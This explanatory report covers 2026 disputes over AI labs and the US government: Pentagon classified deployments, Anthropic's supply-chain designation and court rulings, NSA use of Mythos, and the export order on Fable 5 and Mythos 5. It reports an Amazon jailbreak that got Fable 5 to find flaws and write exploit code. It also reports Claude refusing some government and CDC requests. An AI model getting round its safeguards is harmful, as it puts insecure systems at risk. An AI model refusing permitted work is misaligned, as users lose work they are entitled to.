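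All eight companies accepted "lawful operational use", a slightly reworded version of the all-lawful-purposes standard. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* explains that the agreements cover two of the Pentagon's security grades for cloud computing. Impact Level 6 is for classified data, and Impact Level 7 is for top secret and other highly sensitive material. An agreement alone does not put a model on a network, and the Pentagon did not tell DefenseScoop which companies already had permission to operate there.

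Of the companies on the list, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide data centres, while OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have their own leading models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department had also begun to seek open models. The developer of an open model publishes the weights, so the Pentagon can copy and alter the model without the developer's help. A closed lab like OpenAI keeps more control over its models, but the Pentagon can now turn to other suppliers if the lab refuses a request.

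By September the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude. Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and that Maven, the targeting and intelligence system built by Palantir, had switched months earlier. Maven's users now had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

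In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a general AI platform for its three million staff and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini, and added Grok and a version of ChatGPT called ChatGPT Mil on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By late September, 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million were using it almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Before the second Trump administration, only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI.

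These numbers are weak evidence about classified work. GenAI.mil is cleared only for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data, and ChatGPT Mil is meant for planning, logistics and administration. The platform is closer to the office software that Microsoft sells the Pentagon than to a secret weapons project. It may also lag behind the tools civilians have. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil could not be linked to an email inbox.

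Pentagon officials also plan to offer frontier models on their secret and top secret networks and inside special access programmes, which restrict information more tightly than an ordinary top secret clearance. A shortage of computing power may slow this down. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that the department did not have enough.

### Running a model on a classified network

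A trained model can run without any connection to the company that made it. The operator needs a copy of the weights, suitable chips, and software that passes questions to the model and returns its answers. In a classified deployment, all of this sits inside the classified network, so the questions and answers can stay there too.

The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos is the clearest public example. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before answering, on it and then move the machine to a classified network. In May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a model the public had been able to use since April, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

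Researchers first used Venado for many kinds of science. Its move to a secure network in August opened it to weapons research and cut off several unclassified projects. Researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, now ask the model questions from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Los Alamos says they use Venado to study subjects including the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats.

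OpenAI cannot update this copy over the internet because the laboratory's computers are not connected to it. A newer model requires another delivery and someone with permission to install it. The copy was soon out of date because OpenAI released GPT-5 publicly in the same month that Venado began its classified work with o3.

The closed network also limits what OpenAI can learn. The company knows which model it delivered, but its servers do not receive the questions that weapons scientists type. An employee with a clearance might see some of the work at the laboratory, but could not lawfully describe the secret parts to colleagues who lack one.

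OpenAI describes its arrangement with the Pentagon as "cloud-only", meaning that the model runs in data centres and not on drones or soldiers' own devices. OpenAI also says it runs the "safety stack", the set of checks around the model. These include classifiers, which are programs that look for forbidden requests or answers. The company says it can update the classifiers and verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines.

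To check for misuse, OpenAI needs some access to a classified system, and it relies on engineers and safety researchers with clearances. They may be able to see misuse that OpenAI's managers can't legally hear about in detail. The "System Oversight" section might explain what these employees can inspect, whom they may tell and whether they can stop a use they object to. As long as that section stays secret, outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the checks work.

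Anthropic had less access under its earlier arrangement. Palantir ran the secure software and Amazon ran the cloud that Claude operated on (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic says it could not see how the military used the model. Both setups count as deployment on a classified network, so readers can't tell from that phrase alone how much a lab can see or change.

### Selling, adapting and developing

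When a lab sells a finished model, the military gets something the lab has already built for other customers. The research behind it took place outside the secrecy system, and outsiders can usually test the public version. Venado's copy of o3 is this kind of sale, although armed guards delivered it. The versions of ChatGPT and Grok on Maven may also be this kind of sale, unless the companies altered them first.

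Adapting a model means changing a finished one for military use, and the changes can be small. ChatGPT Mil is a custom product, but its main features are chat, files and projects, and it may well run on ordinary weights with different settings. OpenAI's models are also part of a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that obey spoken orders. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that the models' role is to turn voice commands into digital instructions, which need not involve any retraining. The mission models involve more adaptation, since the contract requires OpenAI to refine models designed for national security.

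In March 2026 The Decoder reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on secret data. A copy of the model would go into an accredited data centre, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. Until then, models on classified networks could process secret documents but could not be trained on them.

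The difference matters because training changes the weights. A model that reads a secret report during a conversation keeps no trace of it in its weights, but a model trained on the report may later repeat parts of it to someone else. *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026) gives the example of a spy's name reaching a part of the department that has no right to know it. The altered weights would probably have to stay on secure machines permanently, so most of the lab's staff could never examine a model the lab had helped to make.

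A lab would be developing capability in secret if its researchers created new methods, or trained a new leading model, under classification from the start. Outsiders would have no public version to compare with the result. The contract documents contain no clear sign of such work. The $2 million publicly committed to OpenAI's prototype agreement would not pay for training a frontier model, and the engineers OpenAI lends to the military are assigned to help people use its system.

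The national laboratories offer another possible route. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million to build "transformational" AI models with industry, and that partnerships let companies train and test models on computers designed for national security work. The means therefore exist, or soon will, but much of the AI training at these laboratories takes place on less restricted systems, and Venado's known use is running a model that OpenAI had already finished.

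The evidence therefore shows sales beyond doubt and some adaptation, but it neither shows nor rules out secret development. OpenAI scores 1 to 2 for classified work, based on its work with the Pentagon and NNSA. Level 1 is certain, because staff with clearances support its models on classified systems. Level 2 would require whole projects to be classified, including some research or training. The blacked-out deliverables might describe such projects, but the redactions don't prove it, since the government also hides text to protect commercial secrets.

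Google and SpaceX get the same range, but on less evidence. Google agreed to give classified briefings and to supply models for classified networks, and SpaceX's Grok already runs on Maven. OpenAI's score could depend on the hidden text about mission models. It stays at 1 if the company refines those models in its own offices with unclassified test questions, but rises to 2 if the company trains them on secret data in a government-approved facility.

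## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its work for the NSA

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test of chain-of-command authority than a contract is. A lab signs a contract willingly, so the contract can't show whether the lab is able to refuse an order. In February 2026 Anthropic turned down a direct demand from the secretary of war, and the government punished it. A few months later the Financial Times reported that some of Anthropic's engineers were working inside the NSA, an intelligence agency that is part of the Pentagon.

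### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, on looser terms than Anthropic gives commercial customers. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), by January 2026 the usage policy for military customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control.

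These two limits were written down but not enforced. Claude Gov, the government version of Claude, records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the system can't block requests.

In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept use for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would offer little protection. He offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

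Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, negotiated on its behalf and thought Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. He told the court in a declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any further part in military decisions. But Michael's concern about the call was valid, because an officer who needed an exception during an operation would have depended on a company's answer.

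Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that his other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would label it a danger to national security and bar its products from covered defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

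### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, when the United States was arming for the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. The president can also direct how companies distribute scarce materials, services and facilities. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. In 2020 President Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. In 2023 President Biden used a milder power in the Act, for gathering information about industry, to make AI labs report on their largest training runs.

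It is uncertain whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or wants something it doesn't sell. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were regular terms, since its policy for the Pentagon had always contained them. But the department can override those grounds, and the government might have replied that it was only ordering a model it already used. An order to train a new version for autonomous weapons would have been harder to defend, because Anthropic had never sold such a model.

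Hegseth did not carry out this threat, so the courts never had to rule on it. The threat still matters for chain-of-command authority, because the Act was the only tool he mentioned that could have forced Anthropic to do what it had refused to do. The Pentagon already had a copy of Claude with no technical barrier to either forbidden use, so an order would mainly have secured later versions on the government's terms.

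Even an order under the Defense Production Act would not make a lab a military site. General Motors remained a car company after it made ventilators under such an order. A binding order to supply one product is level 2 at most, because it covers certain projects and does not affect the rest of the firm.

### The bans of February and March

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that relied on it six months to stop. A little over an hour after the order, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and added that no firm doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

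The ban on dealings with Anthropic could have done the most damage. Amazon and Google both supply the Pentagon, and Anthropic rents computing power from them to train and run Claude. Hegseth's announcement, read literally, required them to choose between Anthropic and the military. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban.

Among civilian agencies, the Treasury and the State Department also dropped Claude within days, and the nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

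Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Its factual basis was a four-page memorandum Michael had written the day before. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close". Anthropic received the designation letter the same day, but according to its brief in the Washington case, the determination behind the letter did not arrive until 19 March, ten days after the company went to court.

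Two courts became involved because Hegseth had acted under two laws. A 2010 law lets him exclude suppliers from purchases for national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives him a similar power. As Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, a company excluded under the 2018 act can go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the 2010-law designation and the wider bans in an ordinary federal court in San Francisco. Michael later accused the company of shopping for a friendly court.

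The government interpreted its designation of Anthropic narrowly once it had to defend it. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, reports that government lawyers told the San Francisco court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The lawyers said contractors could even use it as a general tool for writing software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

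### The San Francisco ruling

On 27 August, Lin struck down the designation under the 2010 law and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban on dealings with military suppliers. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism that the First Amendment protects. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had partly blamed the growing risk on its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum.

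Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the danger that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Michael had first warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a deployed model, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with future versions. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

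Hegseth had also skipped mandatory steps. The law required him to consider less drastic measures first, and the record contained no sign that he had. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the bans took effect, which violated its right to due process.

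The government's other actions made its fears hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security three days before he called it a danger. Officials also kept discussing Anthropic's newest model with the company after the designation.

Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers, and her ruling doesn't require it to buy Claude.

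Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, thought Lin had underrated the Pentagon's problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on. This is the best argument for the government. But Thayer also accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. On that view, the Pentagon could have taken up Amodei's offer of a handover and done nothing further.

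Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal. The government had already appealed a temporary order that Lin issued in March, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. On 8 April its judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while the case went on. They weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI models "a fundamental black box". She and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that this unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, could justify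 the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September the court ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude in its systems posed a risk of the kind the Act covers. The majority pointed to restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way. Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

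Lin had treated similar incidents as much less serious. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In another case, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

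The two courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

The D.C. Circuit majority's account is more worrying than Lin's for a lab that wants to refuse the Pentagon's demands, because it would mean that refusing was enough to justify the exclusion and that the law allows it. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and a lab that refused quietly might have lost only its contract.

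Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", and in her dissent she argued that Anthropic did not meet the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. (Clearinghouse has her arguing that Anthropic did meet it, but that was the majority's position, so a "not" has probably dropped out of the summary.)

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), a news site's account of the petition, sets out its four arguments:

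- The ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.
- Hegseth skipped the advance notice that Congress required, citing urgency in a single sentence, and the majority wrongly treated this as harmless.
- An American company received less procedural protection than organisations that the government lists as foreign terrorists.
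- The majority found no retaliation despite Hegseth's own words about the company's ideology.

Anthropic has a reasonable chance of a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and thinks it will probably rehear this case too. Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

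### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the bans. One partner had already switched to a rival model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

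These are the company's own estimates, and the courts prevented part of the damage. Lin's temporary order of 26 March suspended the measures challenged in her court within a month. The government later pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue as proof that it had not suffered, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came while her order was protecting the company. So it is unknown whether Anthropic could have survived the full ban, which would have forced Amazon and Google to choose.

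The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld has applied since March, and Anthropic is still in business. But its customers may go further than the designation requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

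In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That period ended at the start of September, before the Pentagon had finished moving to other suppliers. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because any lab may fall behind.

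The Pentagon has less need to command any one supplier now that it has several. Anthropic's refusal therefore preserved the company's own terms but probably changed little about how the military uses AI.

### Mythos and the engineers at the NSA

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026. It limited access because it feared that people could use the model to find security flaws and break into computers. It briefed senior officials before making Mythos available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. By mid-April, the press was reporting that the NSA was using it.

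The timing is odd because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had excluded Anthropic. Lin's March order had suspended Trump's ban, but the designation under the 2018 Act was still in force. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Officials may have decided that the model's skill at cybersecurity outweighed their concerns about Anthropic.

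In June the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to the NSA to help its staff use Mythos. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) says the story reported that the agency was using the model to attack foreign computer systems. But *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same story, adds that it was unclear whether the engineers or the model took an active part in hacking operations. The engineers' presence at the agency is therefore better established than their involvement in any attack.

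Offensive use would not have broken either of Anthropic's limits, because its policy for military customers had allowed offensive cyber operations since at least January. Compliance with the limit on surveillance is harder to judge, because the NSA mainly intercepts communications and the terms on which it uses Mythos are not public. If those terms include the ban on mass surveillance of Americans, part of the Pentagon has accepted a condition that Hegseth called an attempt to seize a veto. If they don't, Anthropic dropped a limit for the NSA that it was defending in court.

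Later in June an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found flaws in highly sensitive classified systems within hours. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that intelligence agencies were testing their own defences. The official did not claim that the model had exploited the flaws. The test helps explain why the agencies want Mythos, but it is not evidence that they control Anthropic, since any customer can test its own systems with a product it has bought.

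At about the same time, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, one of two models that the Commerce Department had made Anthropic withdraw from the market that month. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the loss to the White House, so political officials were deciding what an intelligence agency could use. Their decision shows that the NSA could not count on keeping the model, even with Anthropic's engineers on hand. It doesn't show how much power the agency has over Anthropic.

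### Exclusion and command

These events support two opposite readings. The first is that Anthropic is outside the chain of command, because it refused the demand, kept its managers, researchers and models, and then sued the people who had made it.

On the second reading, Anthropic is partly inside the chain of command, and its independence covers little more than two forbidden uses. Lin concluded that the government punished Anthropic to make a public example of it, and the likely audience was other AI companies. All eight suppliers that signed agreements for the classified networks in May accepted the standard that Anthropic had rejected. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff were helping an intelligence agency use the company's most capable model.

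The second reading is right about the pressure, but it wrongly equates losing a customer with taking orders. A company excluded by the government can still do anything except sell to it, while managers of a company under its command can be fined, jailed or replaced for refusing to do a particular thing. The measures against Anthropic look different with this distinction in mind.

| Measure | What Anthropic had to do | Type | Outcome |
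|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling its Pentagon contracts | Nothing | Exclusion | Both courts left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers |
| Designation under the 2018 Act | Nothing | Exclusion | D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic seeks a rehearing |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Nothing | Exclusion | Lin struck it down |
| Ban on dealings with military suppliers | Nothing, but it could have lost key partners | Exclusion, close to coercion | Lin blocked it |
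| Six more months of service | Keep supplying Claude during the handover | Command | Nobody tested it |
| Defense Production Act | Supply Claude without the two limits | Command | Hegseth only threatened it |

Hegseth announced that Anthropic would go on supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the handover. The government was therefore ordering Anthropic to keep serving the military under threat of punishment. Amodei had already offered to help with a handover, so the dispute did not show whether the government could have enforced the order.

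A harsh enough exclusion can also amount to a command, because a lab's managers are free to refuse only in theory if a ban would destroy the lab. The ban on dealings with military suppliers came closest to this, because it threatened Anthropic's computing power as well as its sales. It was also the measure for which the government could find no legal basis. A future Congress could supply one, which would leave labs much less free to refuse.

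The government's arguments in court are good evidence that it did not control Anthropic's research. It tried to keep Anthropic out of its systems because, its lawyers said, it feared that the company might secretly alter a future version of Claude to suit the company's moral and policy judgments, whatever the contract allowed. Officials who could direct Claude's training would have had little reason to fear this.

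It is harder to tell whether the NSA directs the engineers who work there. Under federal purchasing rules, a contractor normally supervises its own employees, even when they work in a government office. An agency needs special legal authority to direct them as if they were its own staff, and Congress has granted such authority for some Pentagon intelligence work. If the engineers work under such authority, NSA officials can give them binding orders. Otherwise, they are more like technicians a manufacturer sends to help a customer with a complicated machine. The engineers also follow the agency's secrecy rules, but those rules don't determine who decides what Anthropic builds.

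Anthropic scores 1 to 2 for chain-of-command authority, and 1 is much more likely. Officials could pressure the company and penalize it for refusing, but its managers could still refuse, and did. A 2 is possible only because of the company's work for the NSA, which involves about six people. The score would clearly be 2 if Anthropic had to obey an order under the Defense Production Act, or if there were proof that it could not recall its engineers.

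This kind of evidence may become rarer. If the September ruling stands, other labs will have a strong reason to accept terms they dislike without a public fight. Outsiders will then find it harder to tell whether a lab agrees with the Pentagon or is afraid to refuse.

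## The order that withdrew two Anthropic models, and government access before release

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon in February because Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel it. On 12 June 2026 the company received an order it had to obey. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told it to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer the same day.

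The two products share one underlying model, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

### What Commerce ordered

American export controls cover more than weapons. The Commerce Department also restricts civilian goods, software and technology that a foreign army or intelligence service could use, and companies need a licence to send these abroad. The department usually publishes a list of controlled items. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Lutnick's letter was one of these, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It worked as follows:

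1. Lutnick named the two models and required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either of them to a foreign person anywhere in the world.
2. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreigners on American soil, including Anthropic's own employees.
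3. Commerce treated access over the internet as a release of the model, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve any foreign user.
4. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Americans lost access to both models because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners, although Lutnick had not banned Americans from using either one. A lab that verified its users' nationality could have kept its American customers, so the same order might do much less damage next time.

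Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This regulation concerns foreign militaries, so citing it does not make the order an act of the American military.

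### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, or access to one as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power now. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

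A copy of the weights would probably count as technology under the export rules, but someone who sends Fable 5 a question and reads the answer never sees the weights. Existing law therefore fits having a copy of a model much better than using one, and Commerce stretched it to cover use.

The best argument for the department's position is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese labs do this. If a competitor can use access to extract much of what a model can do, granting access starts to resemble handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on this argument because the same rules don't restrict releasing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

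Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. In a letter of 18 June, they asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before the government identifies a new technology for control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on whether access is an export.

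Even a power of doubtful legality counts towards the score if it works. Anthropic complied within hours, while a court would probably have needed weeks or months to decide whether the order was lawful.

### The reason given and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic responded that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.

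The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Part of the administration's complaint was that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic replied that the finding was trivial. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It argued that if the whole industry had to withdraw models over such narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop.

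Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but outsiders with Amazon's report could check it because the weaker models were on the market. The government may have had other worries that it kept secret. The published parts of Lutnick's letters contain no technical findings to compare with Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic said the government should have the power to block a release, provided that a statute grants it and the process is transparent and fair. It said this order did not meet that standard.

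### The terms of return

The models came back in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on a list attached to his letter, and to their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to bring back the licence requirement. Commerce lifted the remaining controls, including those on Fable 5, on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

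Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the letter of 26 June followed daily talks that began when the block took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that senior people from Anthropic met Lutnick and other officials, and that the government told the company the restrictions would end once it had dealt with the security concerns. Anthropic had a strong reason to settle quickly, because it had recently filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of more than $900 billion.

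Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, and the company admits that the new classifier also blocks harmless programming work more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong.

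Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

- Officials will get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with company staff on hand to help test them.
- Anthropic will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams to work on "shared government priorities" and give officials a significant amount of computing power for testing and research.
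- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some of these promises continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic presents the rest as its own proposals. Given the timing, the company probably also made them partly to get the models back. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Cooperation on future releases could matter more than the 18 days of controls, because it gives officials a chance to influence a launch before it happens.

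Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's first letter, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that was supposed to make government access voluntary and predictable. Under the order, the NSA's director uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult civilian officials, including the head of CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, but does not need their consent.

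Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom it can choose together with the government. Those partners may get the model long before the public does, so the government could have access much more than a month before the public.

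An earlier draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's comparison of the two versions, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final text also added the commerce secretary, but only as someone the three lead agencies must consult.

Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), "this section" cannot be read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and Commerce's power over exports comes from a statute. Lutnick's letter therefore did not breach the disclaimer, although it undercut the promise that many readers would have taken from section 3(c).

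The European Union also gives officials access to models, but under published legal powers. RUSI regards this as the main difference from the American arrangement, in which outsiders cannot see the criteria that determine which models are covered. The order allows agencies to share their assessment of a model with its developer, but the developer's customers and independent testers have no right to see it.

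### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The government held back a second lab's model before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone. Altman called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. According to Stratfor, OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default".

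OpenAI had been friendlier to the executive order itself. Within days of the signing, it promised the government early access to its covered models, and Altman said the order "gets the balance right", as Lawfare reported. A lab can sincerely support early testing and still dislike being told to delay a launch.

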